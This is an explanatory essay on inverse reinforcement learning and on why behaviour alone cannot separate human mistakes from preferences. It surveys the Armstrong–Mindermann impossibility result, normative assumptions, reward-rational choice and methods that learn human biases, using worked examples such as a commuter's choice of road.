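# Auxiliary data for separating human errors from human preferences

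## Why behavior alone cannot separate errors from preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which represents what a person wants by assigning a number to each action in each state of the world, and searches for behavior that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from observed behavior to the reward function. Economists have studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields have arrived at much the same mathematics.

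Route choice is a popular application. In an early study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, a model correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in a held-out sample. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of uses 110 million trips from Google Maps to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But a system can predict exactly which road a driver will take without showing whether the driver would be better off on another one.

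### The driver on the slow road

Suppose a commuter can get to work in thirty minutes by a fast road or forty by a slow one, and takes the slow road four mornings out of five. Perhaps the slow road runs along a river, and the commuter thinks the view is worth the extra ten minutes. In that case, choosing the slow road is not an error.

The same mornings also fit explanations in which the driver fails to get what they want. Each row below describes a departure from rationality, meaning a way a person's action fails to serve their own reward function.

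| Departure | What goes wrong | In the driver's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False belief | The person acts on a wrong picture of the world | The driver thinks the fast road is still closed for repairs that ended in spring |
| Inattention | Useful information is in plain view and the person does not take it in | A sign at the junction shows both travel times, and the driver never reads it |
| Limited planning | The person does not think far enough ahead | The fast road begins by heading away from town, and the driver compares only the first few turns |
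| Temptation | An immediate pull beats a goal the person holds both before and after | There is a bakery on the slow road, and every evening the driver resolves to skip it |
| Context effect | An irrelevant feature of the presentation shifts the choice | The navigation screen lists an hour-long route first, and next to that number forty minutes looks short |
| Slip of execution | The person decides on one thing and does another | The driver means to take the fast road and misses a badly marked exit |

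The context effect in the table is an example of anchoring, in which people's answers shift toward an irrelevant number.

None of these is unusual. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points to a large behavioral literature on hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to discount a reward steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. Hyperbolic discounting is one standard explanation of temptation. Even professionals hold false beliefs that hurt their play. Rawat and Rust cite work that attributes poor serve choices in professional tennis to the servers' distorted beliefs about their chances.

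The line between an error and a preference is not always clear. In models of "rational inattention", taking in information requires effort, so a driver who never reads the sign may be sensibly avoiding that effort. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the reward function includes the effort, and the reward function is what the observer was trying to infer.

The right response depends on why the driver avoids the fast road. A driver who wrongly believes it is still closed needs to be told that it has reopened. That reminder would be pointless for a driver who loves the river, and a navigation system that kept steering this driver onto the fast road would do harm.

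### Boltzmann rationality

Any method for inferring rewards needs some assumption about how wanting leads to doing. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options exponentially more often. For two roads, it gives

P(slow) / P(fast) = exp(β × (value of slow − value of fast)),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is a coin flip, and as β grows the person almost never errs.

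If we measure value in minutes saved and set β to 0.3 per minute, a driver who cared only about time would take the slow road, which is ten minutes longer, about one morning in twenty. The driver actually takes it four mornings in five, so the odds are 4 to 1. Under the formula, those odds mean the slow road is worth about 4.6 minutes more than the fast one overall, so something about it must be worth almost fifteen minutes. A different β changes the size of this bonus, but no positive β removes it. The calculation therefore treats the bakery, the imaginary roadworks and the badly marked exit all as a preference for the slow road.

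Human errors often repeat, whereas Boltzmann errors are random and become rarer the more reward they lose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would also have to know the exact value of every action, which is unrealistic given the limits of human reasoning. The same paper shows why researchers keep using the Boltzmann model. If we assume only that a person's average loss shrinks toward zero as they learn, their behavior reveals their favorite action in each state but nothing general about the others. Boltzmann-rational choices also reveal how the inferior actions compare, which is enough to bound the error in the inferred reward.

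*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that under a strict standard, where the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, the value of β can be wrong but the rest of the assumed Boltzmann model must be correct.

Even the driver's choice of the fast road on the fifth morning can be explained in two ways. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that the driver never errs and that each option carries a small random payoff, which the driver sees and the observer does not. Much of machine learning instead derives it by assuming that the choice itself is random. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, with suitable scaling, the two derivations give identical behavior, so no amount of driving data can distinguish between them.

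### The ambiguity that more environments can resolve

Even if the Boltzmann assumption were exactly right, the reward would still be ambiguous, in ways researchers have long understood. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change the order of a person's preferences.

A more serious ambiguity comes from moving reward around between states. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s with

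r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × (expected Φ of the next state),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on the next step relative to this one. The new reward raises the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). Choices depend only on differences between actions, so behavior does not change. Kang sets out the proof, along with the converse from earlier work: for a fixed environment and discount factor, two rewards that produce the same Boltzmann-type behavior can differ only in this way.

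Suppose the river road leads to a bridge that no other road reaches. An observer cannot tell a driver who enjoys the river from one who enjoys the bridge. If the city then opens a second road to the bridge, the two drivers may take different roads.

This trick works in general. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that observing behavior under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount rates, determines the reward up to a constant, provided some reward fits both sets of behavior. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition the two environments must meet. Economists more often assume the reward of one "anchor" action in each state and solve for the rest. Lazzati and Metelli describe the general pattern in *Robustness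 in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), where each piece of feedback leaves a "feasible set" of rewards and further feedback can shrink that set by intersection.

All of this assumes that the link between reward and behavior is known. If the driver is acting on a false belief, there may be no reward that fits their behavior in both the first environment and a second one, which at least reveals a problem. There may also be a reward that fits both but is wrong.

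### When the link itself is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the observer has to infer that link as well. Their setup has three parts:

- The reward function R assigns each state and action a number between −1 and 1.
- The policy π is the full rule saying what the person would do in every situation, including situations that never arise.
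- The planner p is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's skill, bias and limitation.

A decomposition of an observed policy π is a planner p and a reward function R that produce it, so that p(R) = π. One decomposition of the driver's policy is that the driver likes the river and plans well, and another is that the driver wants to arrive early but gives in to the temptation of pastry.

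The basic theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner maps R to π. This holds because one planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. So the driver's behavior is compatible with loving the river, hating it, or caring only about something unrelated, such as the price of tin.

A planner that ignores its input is a cheat, but ruling it out requires a view about which planners are plausible, which the observer was supposed to learn from the behavior. In Bayesian terms, the probability of the policy given a reward is an average over planners, which is undefined without a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further premise.

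An agent trying to help a person may do badly if it can't separate the person's errors from their preferences. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy gets and the most it could have gotten. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the agent does, some reward function consistent with the person's behavior gives it at least half the maximum possible regret.

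The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the driver's entire policy, so further observation adds nothing. The policy is a complete table of the driver's behavior, including which road the driver takes if the bakery shuts, if the screen lists the routes in another order, or if a passenger mentions that the fast road reopened in spring. Suppose the driver switches roads after the passenger's remark. Most people would conclude that the driver had held a false belief, but a driver who enjoys following passengers' suggestions would switch too, and the theorem guarantees that some planner makes that reward fit every other row as well. Observing the driver in new environments can resolve ordinary ambiguity, but it does not help here because the table already covers those environments.

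### Three degenerate decompositions

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three decompositions that fit any policy at all.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent: outputs π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | The driver wants nothing and takes the slow road by rote |
| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | The driver wants to do exactly what the driver does |
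| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | The driver hates every action taken, and always takes the worst one available |

The third decomposition takes the second and reverses both the sign of the reward and the way the planner responds to it, which leaves behavior unchanged. Any decomposition can be reversed this way, including the sensible one.

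These pairs predict the driver's actions perfectly, but they are useless for helping the driver because the first two imply that no action was a mistake and the third implies that every action was.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists usually reject silly hypotheses that fit the data by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference does not rule out the three decompositions, although it seems like it should. They measure a decomposition's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, known as Kolmogorov complexity.

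In the simplest decomposition that fits the policy, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, such as one whose planner outputs the policy and ignores the reward, or one whose reward gives 1 for matching the policy. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest decomposition. By the same reasoning, the mirror image of the sensible decomposition, with its reward reversed, differs in length from the original by only a few symbols.

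This much is proved for any programming language in which those extra lines are short. The condition is needed because one can invent a language that encodes the sensible decomposition as a single character. No agreed definition of a "reasonable" language excludes such languages, though ordinary languages express these operations easily.

The proof shows that the degenerate planner-reward pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but it doesn't establish whether the sensible pair is simpler still. If the shortest program for the driver's policy happened to work by feeding a sensible reward to a sensible planner, the degenerate pairs would all be slightly longer, and a strict preference for simplicity would choose correctly. Even a small difference in length could matter a lot, because each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight under the standard simplicity prior. If negating both the planner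 and the reward added ten bits, the negated pair would be about a thousand times less likely than the original.

So Armstrong and Mindermann need a further claim, that the sensible decomposition is not close to the simplest. They label this a conjecture and offer three arguments. First, a sensible decomposition has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as rational. American and Indian subjects explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions. Third, thinkers have looked for a simple rule that extracts preferences from behavior for thousands of years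 without finding one.

These arguments vary in strength. The failure of past searches is weak evidence, as the paper more or less concedes. The complexity of human biases doesn't settle the matter either, because the human policy is also complex and what matters is how the two compare. A stronger argument is that a sensible decomposition determines how far the person's action falls short in nearly every situation, while a degenerate one gives the same trivial answer everywhere. Unless some short procedure can compute all those shortfalls from the policy, the sensible decomposition must be longer. Nobody has found such a procedure. It would also be surprising if the most compact description of a human brain contained a tidy reward function and a separate planner. The conjecture is probably true, but it remains unproven.

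Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. If the measure counts running time as well as program length, the indifferent planner is as simple as before, and the other two pairs also remain simple if the planner is allowed to read the reward function's source code. Limiting only the reward's complexity favors the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity favors the greedy planner. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow hybrids that are indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

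Forecasting traffic requires only the driver's policy, and simplicity is a good guide to that. Helping the driver also requires knowing which part of the policy to serve and which part to correct. Behavior cannot settle this, because every decomposition of the policy makes the same forecast. Physics has a similar ambiguity, since one could split the history of the universe into an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens. That ambiguity doesn't undermine physics, because predictions don't depend on which split is used.

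Later work has mostly accepted this conclusion. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) starts from the premise that methods using behavior alone must make strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions, and Rawat and Rust find relatively little research on inferring the rewards of people who reason imperfectly. Yet people tell each other's mistakes from each other's tastes every day, as the passenger does when mentioning that the fast road is open again, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation, and call these normative assumptions.

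## What extra evidence adds, and the assumption it needs

Suppose the passenger asks about the slow road, and the driver answers, "I thought the fast road was still closed." The answer suggests that the driver held a false belief and took the slow road by mistake, but it doesn't prove this, because speaking is also an action. The driver chose what to say just as they chose which road to take, so the policy includes the answer as well as the driving. The impossibility theorem puts no limit on what counts as an action, so it still applies to this larger policy. For instance, the driver might still love the river and also want to seem practical in front of passengers.

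Adding more human writing and behaviour doesn't help, because the theorem still holds. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) starts with one person's policy, then adds a vast body of human writing, including psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction, and finally everyone else's policies. One of the simplest explanations of all this data is that people are always rational and that their sentences are "speech acts", produced for effect like a dishonest politician's speech. An algorithm that took this view would learn that somebody wrote a psychology paper on bias but would learn nothing about bias from it.

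Words become evidence about wants only with an assumption that links the two.

### The sword and the iPhone

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong works through a very small case. A person receives either a sword or an iPhone, with equal probability, and then declares themselves happy or unhappy with the gift. Their reward function has four parts, any of which can be negative:

- a is the extra reward for getting the sword instead of the iPhone.
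- b is the extra reward for saying "happy" instead of "unhappy", whatever the gift.
- c is a further reward for saying "happy" after getting the sword.
- d is a further reward for saying "happy" after getting the iPhone.

At this stage the two statements are just actions the person can take, with no meaning attached. Armstrong allows two planners, a fully rational one that always picks the better action and a fully anti-rational one that always picks the worse.

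The person says "happy" after receiving a sword and "unhappy" after receiving an iPhone. If they are rational, saying "happy" must give at least as much reward as saying "unhappy" after the sword, so b + c ≥ 0, and no more after the iPhone, so b + d ≤ 0. If they are anti-rational, both inequalities are reversed. Neither inequality includes a, because the person did not choose the gift. Someone who wants a sword and someone who hates swords can therefore behave identically.

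Now assume that expressions of regret carry true information about reward. The person was pleased with the sword and regretted the iPhone, so a ≥ 0. The table shows one set of numbers for each kind of person who would behave this way.

| Planner | a, b, c, d | What the person is like | Fits if stated regret is truthful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | 5, 0, 1, −1 | Wants the sword and likes to say so | Yes |
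| Rational | −5, 0, 1, −1 | Wants the iPhone and likes to pretend otherwise | No |
| Anti-rational | 5, 0, −1, 1 | Wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and botches the lie every time | Yes |
| Anti-rational | −5, 0, −1, 1 | Wants the iPhone, wants to say so, and never manages it | No |

The last row reverses both the planner and the reward of the first row. The assumption about regret excludes this reversed pair, which simplicity could not do. But it does not exclude the incompetent liar in the third row, because it constrains only a, and the liar is odd in c and d.

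This is enough for someone choosing a present, since the person wants the sword under both remaining explanations. To learn whether the person is rational, we have to see them act in a way that raises or lowers their chance of getting the sword. Someone who is pleased to have the sword looks rational if they pursued it and anti-rational if they avoided it. With two kinds of decision, there are also mixed planners, such as one that is competent at getting swords but hopeless at lying. These take longer to describe, so a preference for simplicity now counts against them. If the person's actions match their stated values across many variants of the experiment, the simplest of these explanations is that they are rational.

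The example is easy partly because it starts with so few planners. The indifferent planner, which ignores its input, would fit any reward with a ≥ 0 and still be just as simple. We can infer directly from the assumption which gift the person prefers, but we can learn about their rationality from it only if we already have a short list of ways to be irrational.

### Two forms of the same assumption

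A normative assumption distinguishes between decompositions (p, R) and (p′, R′) that produce the same policy, p(R) = p′(R′). One example is the assumption that stated regret is truthful.

In Bayesian terms, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to it. For two decompositions of the same policy, that ratio is always 1, so the odds never change. A normative assumption supplies a different factor, k. We can apply it as an extra update, multiplying the odds that the person prefers the sword by k when they regret the iPhone, or we can multiply the prior odds by k before observing anything. The result is the same because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. With even odds and k = 9, both methods give a 90% probability that the person prefers the sword. In practice, sometimes only one of the two is feasible to compute, and which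 one varies from case to case.

No observation could show such an assumption to be false. *Normative assumptions* concludes that the assumption is part of the definition of a person's reward, and that we should judge it by whether that definition seems good. A commenter on the essay objects that this takes moral anti-realism for granted. A realist would say there is a fact about what the person values, and that the assumption may be right or wrong about it. The observer is in much the same position on either view, because behavior won't reveal that fact.

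Truthful regret is only a fairly good definition. A person may speak frankly in private but quite differently to a beloved, formal relative who has just given them a present. We could add exceptions for such cases, but a long list of exceptions is complex, which weakens the argument from simplicity that made the sword example work. Some people might also regret everything they choose, so their regret would carry no information about what they wanted.

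### Why labeling the lies does not help

Having people label many statements as honest or dishonest, then training a system to discount the dishonest ones, leaves the same problem because the labels are statements too. If the original speakers supply the labels, the system relies on people to report their own truthfulness, which is what was in doubt. If other people supply them, the labels reflect those people's opinions and biases. People can sometimes check claims about the outside world independently, such as whether the fast road is open, but they have no such check for whether the driver loves the river.

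Labels can still help if we assume that they are more reliable than the statements they describe. We don't know how much a few trusted labels would help, and Armstrong describes two scenarios. In the optimistic one, a handful of examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", gives an algorithm a rough idea of what a preference is. The algorithm can then use the rest of human literature as information about preferences, and also recognize lies, metaphors and exaggerations. In the pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases share so many of the same brain processes that a few examples can't separate them. For instance, anchoring is formally much closer to a taste than to hindsight bias or racial bias. The algorithm then does well on the labeled cases but makes large errors everywhere else.

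In the pessimistic scenario, reading more would not solve the problem. Armstrong's example is a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader would ask whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how warfare has changed since. To answer those questions, the algorithm would already need to understand what people want and where they tend to go wrong, which is what the reading was meant to teach it. Greater intelligence would not fix this, just as it would not fix an image classifier trained on mislabeled pictures.

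### Circular definitions of mistake

Economists face the same difficulty when they ask whether a policy makes people better off. They want to disregard mistaken choices, and most define a mistake, at least implicitly, as a choice contrary to the person's true preferences. The economist Bernheim warns that this definition can become circular, because economists also infer true preferences from the choices that were not mistakes.

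Bernheim's example is the American visitor to Britain who looks only to the left before stepping into the road, despite knowing that traffic comes from the right. Everyone would call this a mistake. The hard part is justifying the label without assuming that we know what the visitor wanted. Bernheim rejects regret as a criterion, on the ground that it arbitrarily favors the person's view after the event over their view before it. He proposes a definition with two conditions:

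- The person chose on the basis of a picture of their options that conflicts with information they had. Bernheim calls this characterization failure.
- Without that failure, the person would have chosen a different option that was available.

He illustrates this with Norma, who must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both, but she misremembers and takes the yellow box, expecting bananas. If she opens it and says only that she wishes she had picked the red one, she may just feel differently now. If she says that she forgot about the pears and would otherwise have picked red, she has identified a mistake. We could also have asked her beforehand what she thought was in the boxes.

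This breaks the circle, since neither condition mentions true preferences. It still needs normative assumptions, and Bernheim states his openly. He assumes that people are the best judges of their own well-being when they understand their options, and that they choose in order to benefit themselves. Without those assumptions, Norma could instead like pears best and bananas least, and always pick whatever she likes less. She would make exactly the same choices, but forgetting about the pears would happen to leave her better off.

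Bernheim's definition is also narrower than the everyday idea of a mistake. If a driver fully understands the consequences of stopping at the bakery and stops anyway, the stop isn't a mistake under this definition, because the driver hasn't mischaracterized anything.

### Looking inside the process

The theorem is about policies, and two people can have the same policy for different reasons. So the process that produced a decision is another kind of evidence.

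*Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* describes Alice, who is playing the last round of a hand against Bob and can only call or fold. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope that letting him win will make him more receptive to her later in the evening.

| | Alice thinks Bob's hand is weaker | Alice thinks Bob's hand is stronger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She wants the money | Call | Fold |
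| She wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

If Alice calls, we can rule out two combinations of belief and goal, but we can't rule out any single belief or goal. Watching the rest of her evening might not help, because even if she wants Bob, she may have played hard earlier so that he would enjoy finally beating a worthy opponent. Asking her might not help either, because people have strong motives to mislead others about poker strategy and sexual attraction.

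Armstrong and Mindermann use a version in which Alice holds a full house and can lose only if Bob has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. They write out two programs that Alice's mind might be running. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, the first to win and the second to lose, and anyone who could read the program would know which Alice was trying to do.

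This works only if the variable named "chance of winning" really is an estimate of the chance of winning. The program would run just the same with the names scrambled. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* illustrates the problem with a program that calls when

w × h₁(Alice's cards, the board) + (1 − w) × h₂(Bob's behavior) > 0.5,

where w sets how much weight the cards get. The meaning of h₁ is fairly clear, because its output rises as Alice's hand improves. All we can see of h₂ is that its output moves with Bob's apparent confidence. Suppose w is zero, Bob looks confident, h₂ comes out low and Alice folds. If the low number means that Bob probably has the better hand, she is folding to save her money. But she may regard Bob as a habitual bluffer, so that the low number means she would probably win. Then she is folding in order to lose.

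Better evidence about h₂ would come from how it connects to everything else. If it adjusts in the right direction each time Bob reveals his cards, it is more plausibly an estimate of his hand. The same essay applies this idea to Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue and a teammate guesses which words on the table it refers to. Bob says "Aquatic", meaning "Dolphin", and Alice picks "New York". Her map of Bob's word associations is bad and gets worse with each round. On its own, that map could just as well belong to someone trying to lose. If it is part of a larger model that Alice uses whenever she sees or thinks about Bob, she is more likely trying to understand him and failing.

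Bernheim shows that people can agree completely on how a choice comes about and still disagree about what it means. In his example, two economists accept a model in which people discard every option that scores below a threshold on one measure and then take the remaining option that scores highest on another. One economist thinks the first measure is how good the option is and the second is how noticeable it is. The other thinks the reverse. They could check which measure better tracks people's reported well-being, but Bernheim expects both to track it, because attractive options tend to be noticeable.

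Brains are harder to read than these programs because nobody has named the variables. A critic in the discussion below *Figuring out what Alice wants* also points out that when I imagine what you want, my brain contains a model in which some outcomes count as good and others as bad, but those are your preferences, not mine. Reading preferences from a brain therefore requires a rule for deciding which of its evaluations are the person's own.

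### Agreement among observers

Almost everyone agrees that anchoring is a bias. When people pay more for chocolate after seeing a high number, hardly anyone thinks they do it because they like high numbers. People also tend to agree on when someone is angry, and they tend to agree that being drunk makes a person less rational.

*Figuring out what Alice wants* proposes using this agreement to extract the normative assumptions people already share, rather than deriving the right ones from first principles. After doing this once, we could apply the assumptions to anybody, whereas learning one person's values doesn't tell us the next person's.

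The critic replies that this is no easier than the original problem. Observers are irrational too, so we would need to separate what they really think about a person from their errors in judging that person. Acting on an observer's current opinion of what someone wants is also dangerous if the observer would change that opinion on learning more. The author concedes that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting preferences, but doesn't think either is impossible. That seems right. Although the proposal has no advantage in theory, it would help considerably in practice if a single set of assumptions worked for everyone.

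It is doubtful that it does. Besides cultural differences and the effects of question order, Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox. The paradox is a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and when the experimenters argued for one of them, some participants reversed their earlier judgment.

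Temptation is another case where observers disagree. Economists often say that people who give in to immediate rewards have "self-control problems", and treat those people's long-run plans as what they really want. Bernheim points out that many cultures emphasize living in the moment, and that people on their deathbeds tend to regret having worked too much. He wonders whether economists who favor the long-run view are successful workaholics who think everyone should be more like them. An observer who shared his doubts might say that the driver's error was the evening resolution to skip the pastry, rather than eating it.

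A decomposition based on such judgments therefore partly reflects the judges. Their agreement is good evidence in a case like anchoring, where it is nearly unanimous, but poor evidence for temptation. When observers disagree, a system doesn't have to decide who is right. Bernheim takes this approach to inconsistent choices. If a person would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how someone presents the decision, and there is no sign that any presentation misleads them, he concludes only that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

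### The working form: reward-rational choice

Researchers who build reward-learning systems seldom write their normative assumptions down as such. The assumptions are in the model of how people give feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that one model covers most kinds of feedback in use, from demonstrations to switching a robot off. It treats every piece of feedback as a choice and has three ingredients:

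- A set of options C, containing everything the person could have done instead. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on.
- A grounding function ψ, which translates each option into robot behavior. This is necessary because the reward function r scores trajectories, meaning whole courses of robot behavior, and a sentence is not a trajectory.
- A Boltzmann choice among the options, with each one valued by its translation.

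Together these give the probability that the person picks option c*:

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β × average reward under ψ(c*)) / Σ exp(β × average reward under ψ(c)),

where the sum runs over every option c in C. A robot can then use Bayes' rule to work backward from the choice to the reward.

In the table's row for language, the options are Λ, the set of all instructions the person might have given. The grounding of an instruction λ is the uniform distribution over G(λ), the set of trajectories consistent with it. The probability of an instruction therefore depends on the average reward of the trajectories it permits. For a speaker who never errs, this becomes the constraint that the trajectories permitted by their instruction have an average reward at least as high as those permitted by any other instruction.

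Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot, "Do not go into the water." A robot that never moves obeys this, but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. To see how the formula captures this inference, suppose the robot can do three things and the speaker is one of two people.

| Robot's behavior | Reward if the speaker wants the goal reached without getting wet | Reward if the speaker wants the robot to stay still |
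| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays put | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the dry path to the goal | 1 | 0 |
| Wades to the goal | −1 | −1 |

The instruction permits staying put and taking the dry path, which average 0.5 for both speakers, so a literal reading doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose the speaker could also have said "Stay where you are" or "Go to the goal", and that β is 2. The formula then gives the first speaker a 58% chance of choosing the water instruction and the second a 26% chance, because the second had a better option. If the robot began with even odds, it should now be about 69% confident that the speaker wants it to reach the goal.

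The result depends on which options the robot assumes the speaker had. If the speaker didn't know that the robot understood "Stay where you are", that option wasn't available to them. Removing it lowers the robot's confidence from 69% to 45%, so the same sentence becomes weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that options nobody states explicitly are risky for this reason. They also warn that a robot with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

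The grounding function determines whether a person's words are evidence about anything besides the act of speaking. If it maps "I'm happy with my gift" to the outcome described, we learn that the person likes the sword, but if it maps the sentence to the act of saying it, we learn only that the person liked saying it. The model also assumes that β is positive, which excludes the anti-rational person in the sword example. With a negative β, the speaker would favor the worst option, and the same words would support the opposite reward.

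The model also has no variable for what the speaker believes, so it can translate "Do not go into the water" into robot behavior but not "I thought the fast road was still closed." To learn from the driver's explanation, a system needs an observation model, which is an assumed statistical link between the sentence and the belief behind it.

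## Known and stated goals

Sometimes an observer already knows what a person wants. A professional tennis server wants to win the game, and Rawat and Rust explain that this knowledge helps researchers identify servers' beliefs. The researchers set the reward to 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, restrict the form the beliefs can take, and infer the beliefs from the serves.

The same approach works for the driver. Suppose the driver has a flight to catch one morning, so only the arrival time matters. If the driver still takes the slow road, the river can't be the reason, so the choice must be some kind of error.

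Knowing the reward removes some degenerate decompositions. If the person pursues a known goal with any success, they are not anti-rational about it. If they act differently in the same situation when their known goal changes, their planner isn't indifferent to the reward. But a planner maps every possible reward function to behavior, and the known goals show only what it does with a few. It might plan sensibly for those and perversely for the rest. To infer unknown goals, the observer has to assume that the person plans the same way when pursuing them. Later behavior can contradict this assumption if no reward would make the learned planner produce that behavior, but it can't confirm the assumption.

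### Learning the planner first

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) was an early test of this idea. The researchers wanted to learn a person's bias from data instead of assuming it. In their motivating example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system that assumed the wrong bias, such as hyperbolic discounting, might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

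They simulated people moving around small grid mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. A neural network played the part of the planner, taking a maze and a reward function and producing a policy. The system could hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until it matched the observed behavior, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards. The researchers tried two settings:

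- **Some known rewards.** The network learns from 7,000 policies with known rewards. The system then freezes it and infers the rewards behind 1,000 more policies.
- **Near-rationality.** The system knows no rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and the system then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 observed policies.

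There were six kinds of simulated person. One was optimal, one was myopic, one was overconfident that its moves would go as intended, and one was underconfident. The other two were hyperbolic discounters. The "naive" one stopped at small rewards along the way, while the "sophisticated" one foresaw the temptation and took a longer, riskier route around it. Each kind also had a noisy version, for twelve in all.

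The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an optimal planner collected when it pursued the inferred reward.

| Method | Average of all twelve | Optimal person | Naive discounter | Noisy naive discounter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained to assume optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 86.4% | 52.8% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
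| Network learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| Network learned from a near-rational start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Exact planning calculation, no learned bias | 71.9% | 98.1% | 96.1% | 47.7% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a neural network. That is right for the noise-free people, but the exact calculation scored only 8.7% on the person whose only defect was Boltzmann noise. Over all twelve people, both learned planners did better than the exact calculation. Exact planning is the better choice only when its assumptions about the person are nearly right.

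The researchers also removed the near-rational start. Planning with the inferred rewards then earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet this version predicted the optimal person's moves in rearranged mazes better than the others did, with 72% accuracy against 62% for the network learned from known rewards. The impossibility theorem would lead us to expect this combination of poor rewards and better predictions.

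The paper recommends a middle ground between learning everything from data and assuming a specific bias. Some later work does this by learning one kind of limitation at a time. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) models each person as having a hidden budget that determines how long they plan, and infers this budget together with their goals. The method matched or beat Boltzmann models at inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers meant, and predicting moves in human chess games.

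*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models people as looking further ahead in some situations than in others. Its inferred rewards had an average correlation with those from a standard method of about 0.75 for 52 people in a pedestrian task and 0.86 for 47 people in a highway task. Modeling foresight this way therefore changed the inferred rewards somewhat, but the correlations can't show which method came closer to what the participants wanted.

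### Learning false beliefs

Known rewards can also reveal what a person believes about how the world works. In a standard model, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and V(s′) is its long-run value. The expectation depends on what the person thinks the action will do. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person is right about this and solves for the reward R. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, take R as known and solve for the person's beliefs.

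One task isn't enough to learn what a person believes their actions do. If the person has only one target, a model in which they believe every action leads straight to it explains anything they do. With several targets, the same beliefs have to explain the person's different behavior across them, which rules that model out.

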